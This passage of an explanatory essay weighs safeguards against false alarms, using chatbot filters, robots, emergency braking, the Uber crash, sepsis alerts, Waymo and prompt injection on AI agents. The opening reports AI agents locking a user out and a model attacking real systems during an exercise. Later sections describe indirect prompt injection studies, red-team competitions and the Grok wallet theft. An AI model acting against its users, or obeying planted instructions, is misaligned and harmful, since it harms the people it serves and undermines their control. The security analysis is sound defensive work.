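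A person at the company reported that agents shut somebody out, but showing why they did so takes a different kind of evidence. simeon_c's theory is that safeguards caused the lock-out, and simeon_c says the theory took two days to form. Neither post includes the agents' instructions or a record of their reasoning, and nobody has repeated the events with the safeguards removed.

Leading models now withstand persistent and highly sophisticated attempts to talk them into helping with weapons or cyberattacks. In the post, simeon_c argues that no human could resist such pressure without becoming paranoid, and that training a model to do so may likewise teach it to treat anything near a forbidden subject as hostile, including its own user. The post describes the result as a trade-off between misuse and misalignment, in which protecting the public from bad users makes the model less safe for well-meaning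 users.

Xue and colleagues showed that refusals spread from harmful requests to harmless ones with similar wording. But they measured only whether a model declined to answer, so their experiments don't show that refusal training causes a model to take action against a user.

There are also simpler explanations, such as that the agents misread an instruction to secure the system, or that one agent's mistaken suspicion spread to the rest. Simeon_c cites the number of recent incidents involving cybersecurity as evidence for the theory, but security work also gives agents the means and opportunity to do damage. The most serious of Anthropic's four incidents, in which a model attacked real systems during an exercise, involved Mythos 5. Simeon_c lists Mythos among the models with reduced cybersecurity guardrails, so agents can evidently behave badly without strong guardrails.

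The post proposes ways to test this. Researchers could write tasks ranging from close to cybersecurity to plainly unrelated, and measure how often agents act against the user in each. Simeon_c predicts a steep rise near the forbidden subject. The subject itself could cause that rise, so a second experiment matters more. It would compare models with and without trained-in safeguards, each combined with filters ranging from none to very strict. If the safeguards are to blame, agents without them should act against their users less often in the same tasks. Simeon_c weakly suspects that filters alone may be enough to cause this behavior, because a triggered filter ends the agent's run.

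Hadad's suggested remedy doesn't depend on who is right about the cause. Hadad accepts that safeguards are "absolutely necessary" but thinks an agent that refuses should only stop and tell the user. The company that provides the model, not the agent, should decide whether someone deserves a ban or a report to the authorities. Hadad imagines the same lock-out at a hospital, where a false alarm during routine maintenance closes the medical records while doctors are treating patients. An outsider might trigger the lock-out on purpose by making an innocent user look guilty.

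In the filter calculation, a rule of this kind limits the harm from a false alarm. If an agent can lock people out, one mistake in 10 million requests may become the most harmful event of the year. If it can only stop, the user loses only the help they needed, though that can still be serious, as Hugging Face found. hadad argues that the rule gives up little protection, because a determined criminal can prevent an agent from interfering much more easily than an ordinary user can.

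### When the possible harm is catastrophic

The case for strict filters is strongest where a single missed request could contribute to mass death. Suppose the four extra requests that the stricter setting catches concern biological weapons, and that a successful attack would do $1 trillion of harm. The stricter setting is then worthwhile if more than one in about 27 million such requests, when missed, would lead to an attack that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Nobody can estimate that probability precisely, but a company would need to be very sure to put it below one in 27 million, and it can't correct a mistake afterwards by adjusting the threshold.

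The argument applies only to the *additional* probability of harm from answering. If the same information is in any library, blocking it prevents nothing. False alarms can also lead to deaths, for example by delaying work on vaccines, which limits how strict a filter should be, as it did for the delivery drones' safety margin. For biological weapons, a very strict filter may still be justified, since far fewer people need the most dangerous details than need help with computer security.

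Even simeon_c, who would remove most cybersecurity safeguards, would keep the filters against biological weapons and remove only the safeguards trained into the model. Simeon_c argues that looser cybersecurity rules would help unskilled attackers but also help companies defend themselves, and that sophisticated attackers are succeeding despite the current rules. Simeon_c suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI check how many of the recent serious attacks involved their models, and calls removing the trained-in cybersecurity safeguards "a no-brainer" if closed models were behind more than half.

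That test would be misleading, because it counts only the attacks that took place. Suppose attackers used closed models in 60 of 100 serious attacks. The share would be 60 per cent whether the safeguards had stopped 5 other attacks or 500. To decide whether to keep the safeguards, the companies would also have to estimate how many of the blocked requests came from people who could have carried out an attack and had no other way to get the help.

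## When cautious vehicles and medical alarms make decisions worse

Excessive caution can do more harm in vehicles and hospitals than in a chatbot, where refusing a harmless request mostly wastes the user's time. This harm can happen in three ways. The cautious action may itself be dangerous, as when a car brakes for no reason and is hit from behind. People may ignore a safeguard or switch it off after too many false alarms. Or many cautious actions at once may overload a shared resource, such as a team of remote operators.

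Making the system less cautious is sometimes the right response. But if the system is bad at distinguishing danger from safety, making it less cautious only replaces false alarms with missed dangers. In other cases the warning is reasonable and the problem is what happens after it, for example if nobody is free to respond.

### Robots that freeze in crowds

In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) studied the "freezing robot" problem. A robot moving through a crowd predicts where each person will go and looks for a path that avoids everyone. Once its surroundings are complicated enough, its planning software rates every path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres.

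One cause is that predictions get worse the further ahead they reach. As an invented example, suppose a robot must avoid a strip 1 + √*t* metres wide around a pedestrian, where *t* is the number of seconds ahead. The strip grows from 2 metres wide at one second to 4 metres at nine. In a corridor 4 metres wide, a single pedestrian then blocks every path nine seconds ahead, even though a person is only about half a metre wide. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this an "uncertainty explosion".

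Trautman and Krause concluded that uncertainty had "little to do" with the problem. Suppose the robot knows exactly how three people walking side by side would move if it weren't there. If the gaps between them are narrower than the robot, it still finds no path. Pedestrians get through such gaps because other people turn a shoulder or step aside. A robot that treats everyone else's path as fixed can't account for this, however accurate its predictions are.

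The remedy was to predict the movements of the robot and the pedestrians together. Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in 488 runs in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. With about one person per square metre, their robot did about as well as one that a person steered by remote control. They also found that an advanced planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler planner, which only reacted to nearby obstacles, failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

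The robot's main fault was therefore a poor model of people, not too much caution. Narrowing the strip it has to avoid would also get it moving, but the robot would then pass closer to people whose reactions it still predicted badly. It also can't always rely on people to cooperate. *Toward Crowd-Sensitive Path Planning* (2017) points out that people, particularly children, don't always keep a safe distance from a robot. A robot required to keep a large distance from people is less likely to hit them, but it waits longer, moves more slowly or takes longer routes. These delays hardly matter in a museum, but a robot that stops in a hospital corridor may block a patient on the way to surgery.

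### Emergency braking with nothing in the way

An unnecessary stop at road speeds can cause a crash. Suppose a car travelling at 80 km/h makes an emergency stop for an obstacle that isn't there. The driver behind, travelling at the same speed, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The second car covers 33 metres before it starts to slow down, so it will hit the first unless it was at least that far behind.

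The US rule on automatic emergency braking, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, includes two tests for false alarms. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those used to cover holes during roadworks. In the other, it drives at the same speed between two stationary cars 4.5 metres apart. The system must add less than 0.25 *g* to the driver's own braking in both tests, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Braking just below that limit for one second would slow the car from 80 to about 71 km/h. In the earlier example, the gap to the car behind would shrink by only about 2.5 metres before its driver reacted.

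Both tests take place in daylight on a dry track with no bridges or signs overhead, so a car that passes them might still brake needlessly under a bridge in the rain. The tests also include too few runs to reveal rare faults. A car that brakes needlessly once every 10,000 kilometres would almost certainly pass, but a million such cars, each driven 15,000 kilometres a year, would brake needlessly 1.5 million times a year.

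The rule also requires cars to brake for pedestrians at up to 73 km/h, including in the dark, and for other vehicles at up to 145 km/h. A manufacturer therefore can't pass simply by making the brakes less sensitive. It can't give drivers a switch to turn the system off either, except in cases such as police vehicles and towing. This protects drivers who would switch off a useful system because it annoyed them, but it also prevents drivers from switching off a faulty one.

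The automatic emergency braking requirements apply to most new cars from September 2029, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which wrote the rule, has proposed moving the date to September 2031. NHTSA announced the proposal on 24 November 2026 in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The public has 60 days to comment, so the 2029 date still stands. NHTSA says that current systems don't consistently avoid collisions at high speeds and in poor light. It has also asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking.

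Delaying the rule would also delay its expected safety benefits. When NHTSA adopted it in 2024, the agency projected that it would save at least 360 lives a year and prevent more than 24,000 injuries, according to Harris, Cheatum and Brown's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026). Doubling these figures would not give the effect of a two-year delay, because almost all new cars already have some form of automatic braking, and cars that meet the stricter standard would replace older ones only gradually. A safety group quoted in Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The car industry's trade association has sued over the rule, which it says will frustrate drivers without really improving safety.

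### The Uber car that waited a second

Worry about false alarms can also lead engineers to weaken a safeguard too much. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, describes what the car's software did.

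Uber's engineers feared that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently for nothing, so they programmed it to delay its response for one second after detecting an emergency. During that second, the software checked the danger and looked for another path, or the human operator took over. The car would then brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gently, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

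| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and held back the brakes |
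| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gently |

The car hit her at 63 km/h (39 mph). A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that it would have hit her at about 28 km/h if it had braked at Uber's maximum of 7 metres per second squared as soon as it recognised the emergency. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. With that limit, the car would still have been travelling at about 56 km/h, so removing the one-second pause alone would have achieved little.

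The larger problem was that the system couldn't classify the woman consistently. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of how she had moved, so it never identified that she was crossing the road. Its designers also hadn't programmed it to account for people crossing away from a marked crossing. The car was about 107 metres away when its radar first detected her. With better tracking, it could have stopped by braking at less than 2 metres per second squared and wouldn't have needed an emergency stop.

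The design around the software was also poor. The operator was supposed to take over during the one-second pause, but the car gave no warning when the pause began. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It described her long distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people stop paying attention to a machine they are supposed to supervise. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. Long periods without trouble can make people stop watching, much as frequent false alarms can make them ignore warnings.

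Uber's converted Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off while its software was driving. It did this because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands, not because of false alarms. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its own system switched on. The car avoided the woman in 17 of them and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, got similar results on a test track, where a standard car of the same model avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

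After the crash, Uber removed the one-second pause, let the car brake to soften an impact and reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h, down from 72 km/h, and had also improved the tracking, so the result doesn't show that the old software could have done without the pause at the old speed.

### Sepsis alerts and the people who receive them

Hospitals want sensitive alarms for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, because treatment is urgent. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that associates each hour's delay in treatment with a 4 per cent increase in mortality. In 2018 Epic, an American medical-records software company, released a model that gives every patient a sepsis score. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, but outside evaluations from 2021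 onwards found that it often performed poorly. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 on the ranking scale used for the Covid models, where 0.5 is chance.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 visits to four US health systems. The model calculated a new score every 15 minutes. For each health system, the researchers chose the alarm threshold that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The table shows their results, except for the share of visits flagged, which is calculated from their other figures.

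| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Visits flagged | Flagged visits with sepsis | Alerts per case in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 19% | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 15% | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 8% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 5% | 20% | 21 |

Sepsis was more than twice as common in Michigan as at MetroHealth, yet a flagged patient in Michigan was less likely to have it, because the model wrongly flagged 17 per cent of patients without sepsis there and only 4 per cent at MetroHealth. Rare conditions also produce many false alarms, as they do for chatbot filters, but rarity doesn't explain this difference. Raising the threshold in Michigan would reduce false alarms, but the model already misses 40 per cent of cases there and would then miss more. The main problem in Michigan is that the model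 is poor at telling patients with sepsis from those without it, perhaps partly because a large specialist hospital has more complicated patients.

The second version of the model was better at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it, so it flagged about half as many patients for each case it caught. When both versions were set to catch 60 per cent of cases, 7 to 14 per cent of the patients flagged by the first had sepsis, compared with 13 to 26 per cent for the second.

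The 60 per cent figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores in the first hour until a blood count result is available, because these early scores are unreliable. The Thai eye-screening system rejected dim photographs for a similar reason. The researchers excluded the 10 to 30 per cent of sepsis cases that met the criteria during that hour without a blood count. If these cases are counted as missed, the model caught only 42 to 54 per cent of all cases.

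An alert helps only if somebody acts on it, so a more sensitive alarm can protect fewer patients if it causes alarm fatigue. Suppose an alarm catches 60 per cent of cases and nurses act on 90 per cent of the correct alerts. It then helps in 54 per cent of cases. A more sensitive setting catches 80 per cent, but the extra false alarms lead nurses to act on only 60 per cent of correct alerts, so it helps in 48 per cent. In this example, the more sensitive setting is better only if nurses act on more than 67.5 per cent of correct alerts.

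A hospital would therefore need to measure how its staff respond before choosing a threshold. Wong and colleagues counted alerts but didn't measure those responses or whether the model reduced deaths. Staff responses may also have affected the accuracy figures, because the study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompted those orders could be counted as correct even if the patient didn't have sepsis. The number of sepsis diagnoses didn't change noticeably after the hospitals introduced the second version, which suggests that this effect was small.

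The alerts can still be worth having. When the model flagged a patient correctly, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis. If one in ten patients with sepsis dies, each hour's delay really does raise this risk by a relative 4 per cent, and every correct alert speeds up treatment by an hour, then treating 250 patients an hour earlier would save one life. At 21 to 35 alerts per case, staff would have to deal with about 5,000 to 9,000 alerts, which would take roughly 175 to 290 hours at two minutes each. Many hospitals would consider that worthwhile. If staff ignored half the correct alerts but still spent time on all the others, saving one life would take about twice as much work.

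Wong and colleagues suggest silencing repeat alerts for the same patient for eight hours and having nurses check flagged patients at the bedside. Silencing them substantially reduces interruptions, but the remaining alerts are no more accurate.

### Waymo's backlog

A cautious rule that works well for one vehicle can fail when hundreds follow it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected as many as 130,000 customers at one point. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

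Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the requests arrived faster than Waymo could answer them, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

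Queues of this kind can grow very suddenly. If requests arrive at a rate λ and staff can answer them at a lower rate μ, then after *t* minutes a new request has to wait

$$\Big(\frac{\lambda}{\mu}-1\Big)\,t$$

minutes. Suppose staff can answer 80 requests a minute. At 70 requests a minute, there is hardly any queue. At 100 a minute, a car that asks for help half an hour into the power cut waits 7.5 minutes, and one that asks after two hours waits half an hour. Staffing based on an average day gives no protection, because a power cut makes all the cars need help together. The calculation for the lorry of parcels, which assumed independent errors, had the same weakness.

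A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford University, says some of the stationary robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. That is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately. The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). More staff wouldn't help a car that had lost its connection to them. The article warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could be a hazard after an earthquake, flood or fire.

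Waymo's cars could generally recognise a dark traffic light and knew what to do at one, so poor discrimination explains less here than it does for the Uber car or the sepsis alerts. Asking for confirmation was also reasonable for a single car. The main fault was a system design that made many cars depend on the same limited group of people at once. Waymo kept the confirmation rule as its fleet grew, and the rule became too cautious for the number of people available to answer.

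Waymo paused its service during the power cut and afterwards began giving its cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce the number of requests to staff, but it also removes some checks that may have prevented mistakes. Waymo hasn't said how often its staff told a car not to proceed. If they would have stopped one dangerous crossing in every 1,000 crossings, removing the checks at all 7,000 junctions would have allowed about seven dangerous crossings that day. The company would have to weigh those against the harm from blocked streets, including any delay to ambulances and fire engines.

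## Protecting the system around the model instead

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, uses a tank of flammable gas to explain why a stronger part doesn't always make a system safer. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst. But if the pressure keeps rising, the tank eventually bursts at a much higher pressure, and the explosion is more violent. A relief valve that lets gas out in time prevents the explosion, even if the walls are thin. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on machine learning products, applies the example to models. A more robust model makes fewer mistakes, but its robustness doesn't limit the harm from those it still makes.

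Real pressure tanks have both strong walls and a relief valve. According to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, an intact pressure vessel should burst at no less than 2.35 times its maximum allowed pressure, which is 23.5 bar for a tank approved for 10 bar. Walls twice as strong would raise that to 47 bar, but the tank would then contain about twice as much gas when it burst. A valve that opens at 11 bar keeps the pressure well below both figures. The valve can fail too, and a research report for HSE warns that relief systems sometimes have too little capacity. The spare strength in the walls gives a slow or undersized valve more time to work.

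### Defences that leave the model unchanged

Raff and colleagues, who devised the break-even test for hardening, recommend several defences against deliberate attacks that don't require a more robust model.

An attacker who can relabel stored examples from "fraud" to "honest" can teach a bank's payment model to make mistakes. To prevent this, the bank can attach a digital signature to each example and its label as soon as an employee labels it. Any later change makes the signature invalid, so the bank can detect it and restore an earlier copy of the data. Signatures don't stop a dishonest employee from choosing the wrong label, but having several people label each example makes that harder.

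A company can also limit who may query the model, for example by requiring a credit card or an access key. Attackers often need many attempts to find an input that works, and these limits make the attempts slower and easier to trace. However, honest customers have to go through the same checks.

Rules written by people and applied independently of the model can block an action that the model has wrongly approved. For example, a bank might delay every payment of more than $5,000 to a new account by a day, whatever the model predicts. A fraudster might make a $6,000 payment look honest to the model, but the bank would still delay it because the fraudster can't disguise the amount. The fraudster could still split it into two smaller payments, so the bank would also need to limit the daily total.

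Regular retraining shortens the useful life of an attack, because one developed against the current model may not work on the next. But the company has to train and test the model again each time.

The bank can estimate how common attacks are by auditing random payments. If its experts investigate 5,400 payments and find no attacks, it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one payment in 1,800 is an attack. That was the break-even rate when a mistake on an attack cost 100 times as much as an ordinary one, so the bank can decide against hardening without knowing the exact rate. If the experts find one attack, they have to investigate about 8,500 payments in total to justify the same decision. This assumes that they recognise every attack they see and that attacks don't become more common afterwards.

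### Which attacks call for a robust model

Raff and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker does and how much the attacker knows about the model. Poisoning means tampering with the training data, and evasion means altering an input to cause a mistake. Adversarial training defends against evasion.

| Attack | Attacker has little or partial knowledge | Attacker has full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
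| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Extracting training data or copying the model | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Impractical |

An unrealistic attack is unlikely to happen unless the company has been negligent. An impractical attack requires so much information that the attacker would probably have an easier way to do the same harm. For example, someone who could secretly alter a hospital's scans to fool its model could more easily change the patient's record. A solvable attack could happen, but the company has a good remedy other than hardening the model, such as adding a little randomness to its answers so they reveal less about any one person in the training data. The company needs a robust model only for realistic attacks.

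Even realistic attacks fail more often than laboratory results suggest. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for attackers with full knowledge. In the earlier payment example, a 33 per cent success rate would raise the break-even cost of a mistake on an attack from 55.5 ordinary mistakes to about 190.

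Raff and colleagues also examined eight published cases. In one, researchers stuck a printed pattern on a hat to stop a face-recognition system from identifying the wearer. The trick worked much less well on other recognition models. Raff and colleagues suggest cropping the hat out of the picture or varying the threshold for a match, and neither change requires a more robust model. A conspicuous sticker may also draw the attention of a guard at an entrance, but that doesn't help when a camera scans a crowd and nobody is watching the pictures.

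A weakness in Cylance, an antivirus product, had no such easy remedy. The product used a model to detect malicious files and a list of trusted software to reduce false alarms. The list was a safeguard outside the model, but it helped attackers evade detection. Anyone could obtain a copy of the product, take it apart and study the list. Malicious files that contained text associated with the trusted software then passed as harmless. Because the detector ran on the attackers' own computers, the company couldn't see or limit their queries. Raff and colleagues therefore consider a robust model one of the few workable remedies.

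The detector doesn't need to resist every change, though. Adding harmless text to a malicious program leaves it malicious, so a detector that ignores such additions runs little risk of excessive invariance. Raff and colleagues say that defences based on knowledge of the particular problem can be more robust than general ones at a lower total cost, and they describe one from malware detection that remained effective for several years.

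The Cylance attack relied on full knowledge, the kind that the table lists as impractical. That description fits a typical company, but not one that ships its model to customers or uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and study.

### Whether most companies can do without one

Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies don't need a robust model yet, but they have no data on how many companies attackers target. They filled in the table using what they call "our judgment", and took most of the eight cases from a public list of known attacks, which leaves out any attack that nobody noticed or disclosed. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that attacks on machine learning systems are much more frequent than many practitioners realise. It also reports that security researchers often study situations unlike real attacks, which supports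 Raff and colleagues' complaint about laboratory results.

They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models other firms build into their products. They also expect the need for robustness to grow, because the model may be the easiest target left once companies have fixed their ordinary security problems.

A large loss can sometimes be prevented without hardening the model. In one of the eight cases, thieves used stolen photographs and faked videos to get past face recognition at a Chinese government tax office, and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues propose having people register in person and receive a cryptographic key to prove their identity, which would have protected the office even if its model was easy to fool.

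The conclusion is weakest for language-model agents, which can read a user's email, browse the web and make payments. Raff and colleagues' limits on access work when attackers have to query the model themselves. But an agent also reads text written by strangers, who don't need an account to reach the model this way, and the model can't reliably separate the user's instructions from instructions in that text. Security researchers call such planted instructions *indirect prompt injection*.

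### How common and costly attacks on agents are

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web pages from October 2025 and found planted instructions on 9,676 of them, or about one in 124,000. Site owners had placed about 80 per cent of these themselves, and many were harmless, such as requests for random numbers or a story. The search looked for known phrases on public pages, so it missed disguised instructions and most social media. In a similar search, Google found mostly pranks and crude experiments, but the number of malicious instructions rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026.

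Khodayari and colleagues also had 13 models summarise pages that contained planted instructions. The models followed these instructions 3.9 per cent of the time when given the page as plain text, but only 1.1 per cent of the time when given a snapshot that preserved its structure. Changing the format prevented nearly three quarters of the hijackings without changing the models. However, the share of runs that ended in an error rose from 0.7 to 3.5 per cent. If errors increase equally on ordinary pages, an agent that reads pages at random would make about 124,000 extra errors for every hijacking the snapshots prevent. The problem may be smaller for models that can process long inputs, since the researchers attribute most errors in the richer formats to pages that were too long for some models.

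A skilled attacker is more likely to hijack an agent than the average web page is. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to get agents to do something harmful, usually without the user noticing. They succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2 per cent of the time. The rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so real attackers would usually do worse. But even a low rate gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of success, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 200 would succeed.

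Some recent models do better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that less than 1 per cent of attacks carried over from this competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, though more sophisticated attacks may still work. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a different set of attacks and models and found that 19.6 per cent of attack runs succeeded on average.

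IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) covers 602 organisations that had suffered data breaches. Incidents involving prompt injection cost an average of $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. About one in five organisations reported an attack on its AI models or applications. Alston Privacy reports that this share rose from 13 to 21 per cent in a year. Because the study covered only organisations with a breach, it can't show how likely a typical company is to have one.

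Of the organisations with an AI-related breach, 92 per cent lacked proper access controls for their AI. Such controls were uncommon across the study, with only 40 per cent of organisations reporting that they used them, but the difference suggests that they help. IBM, which sells security products of this kind, adds that the causes often lay in connected software or badly configured cloud services rather than in a particular model.

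Raff and colleagues prefer to protect the system around the model, and that preference therefore suits agents better than their low estimate of the risk does. Every model in the competition was vulnerable, so a company has to limit what a hijacked agent can do, however well it has hardened the model. For example, an agent that can read invoices but can't send money can't pay a fake invoice, even if it mistakes it for a real one. The drawback is that a person then has to approve or make every payment.

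### Declining to answer

A system can also work with a smaller safety margin if the model declines to answer in difficult cases, which researchers call abstention. If a radiologist's reading of an X-ray costs $40 and a wrong answer from the model does $2,000 of harm on average, the model should refer to the radiologist any film it has more than a 2 per cent chance (40/2,000) of getting wrong.

This requires a good estimate of that chance. The National Academies describe one approach, in which a model gives a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to include the right one, say, 99 per cent of the time. The hospital can act on a set that contains only "pneumonia", but a radiologist looks at the film if the set also contains "healthy". The guarantee can fail when the hospital changes scanners, because developers calculate it from earlier films. A set with a single answer looks equally certain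 whether that answer is right or wrong.

Another approach is to check whether the answer stays the same when the input changes slightly, and to distrust it if it doesn't. According to the textbook chapter, a rigorous check can take as much computing as several thousand ordinary runs of the model. If one run takes a hundredth of a second, 3,000 runs take half a minute, which may be acceptable for reading an X-ray but not for driving a car.

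Google's eye-screening system in Thailand gave no result for 21 per cent of photographs rather than guess, but those patients then had to see a specialist elsewhere. AI agents rarely decline when they should. In the *INFUSE* tests, no model refused in more than 1 per cent of runs. Recognising an attack isn't always enough to stop it, since Khodayari and colleagues recorded six cases in which a model identified a planted instruction and still followed it.

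### Falling back on a simpler system

When a model declines to answer or fails, a simpler system can take over. Volvo's standard emergency braking could have done this in the 2018 Uber crash. It avoided the pedestrian in 17 of Volvo's 20 simulations, without any improvement to Uber's software.

Uber had switched off the car's automatic braking because it could conflict with Uber's own driving system. A company that wants a fallback therefore has to design it to work with the main system, and maintain and test both. The simpler fallback may also perform worse, as when a language model's filter sends a harmless request to an older model.

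A fallback can fail because the main system is wrong but has high confidence, so it never hands over control. This is one reason to let emergency braking act on its own measurements. People can also be a poor fallback if too many cases reach them at once, as happened to Waymo's staff during the San Francisco power cut.

### Adapting to new data

Developers can also update a system as conditions change instead of preparing it for every condition in advance. Wang and colleagues point out that this requires current information and extra resources to respond. If either is missing, the system has to rely on robustness.

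How quickly a system can adapt depends on how soon it receives the right answers. According to the National Academies, a self-driving car can check within a few seconds whether it correctly predicted where a pedestrian would go, and adjusting a model's confidence takes very little data. A hospital may wait days for a diagnosis, and its model may meanwhile repeat the same mistake on hundreds of X-rays.

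The study of planted instructions gives a measure of how useful regular updates are. Khodayari and colleagues checked archived copies of the affected pages to see how long the instructions had been there.

| Time before the October 2025 search | Archived pages that already contained planted instructions |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 93% |
| 6 months | 77% |
| 12 months | 66% |

A blocklist that included every such page when it was compiled would therefore have missed about a third of them if it was a year old, but only 7 per cent if it was three months old. A real blocklist would miss more, because nobody finds every page.

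New data can also make a system worse. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which learned from their messages, to produce racist posts. Raff and colleagues think human review of new data and each new version of the model would have greatly reduced this risk. But such reviews slow down adaptation and don't catch every problem. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training agents on more examples of attacks left them easier to hijack. A large collection of examples may contain the same attack many times, so its size is a poor measure of how many kinds of attack it covers.

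### Safeguards that fail together

Companies often combine several safeguards in the hope that one will work if another fails. Suppose two safeguards each miss one attack in 100. If they fail independently, both miss one attack in 10,000. But if a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that defeats both, both miss about one in 900. Even if the company eliminated every other failure, the shared cause would still let through one attack in 1,000.

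A second language model can check the first one's actions, but it may have the same weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of the competition's 41 scenarios and on several families of models. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) describes four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July, all through the same underlying flaw.

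One mistake can also disable safeguards both inside and outside the model. In Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises, a misconfiguration left the network open and made the models' instructions false. The models' own caution was then the only protection left, but the false instructions gave them a reason to treat real companies as part of the simulation.

A fixed rule is less likely to share a model's weaknesses because it doesn't have to interpret the text. In May 2026, an attacker tricked Grok, xAI's chatbot, into telling Bankrbot, an agent that handles cryptocurrency, to transfer tokens from a wallet linked to Grok. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts their value at $150,000 to $200,000. An earlier version of Bankrbot ignored all messages from Grok, which would have stopped the transfer even though neither model recognised the trick. According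 to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the developers dropped that rule when they rewrote the software and added a stricter one after the theft. The rule also blocks legitimate requests from Grok, so the developers gave up a feature for this protection.
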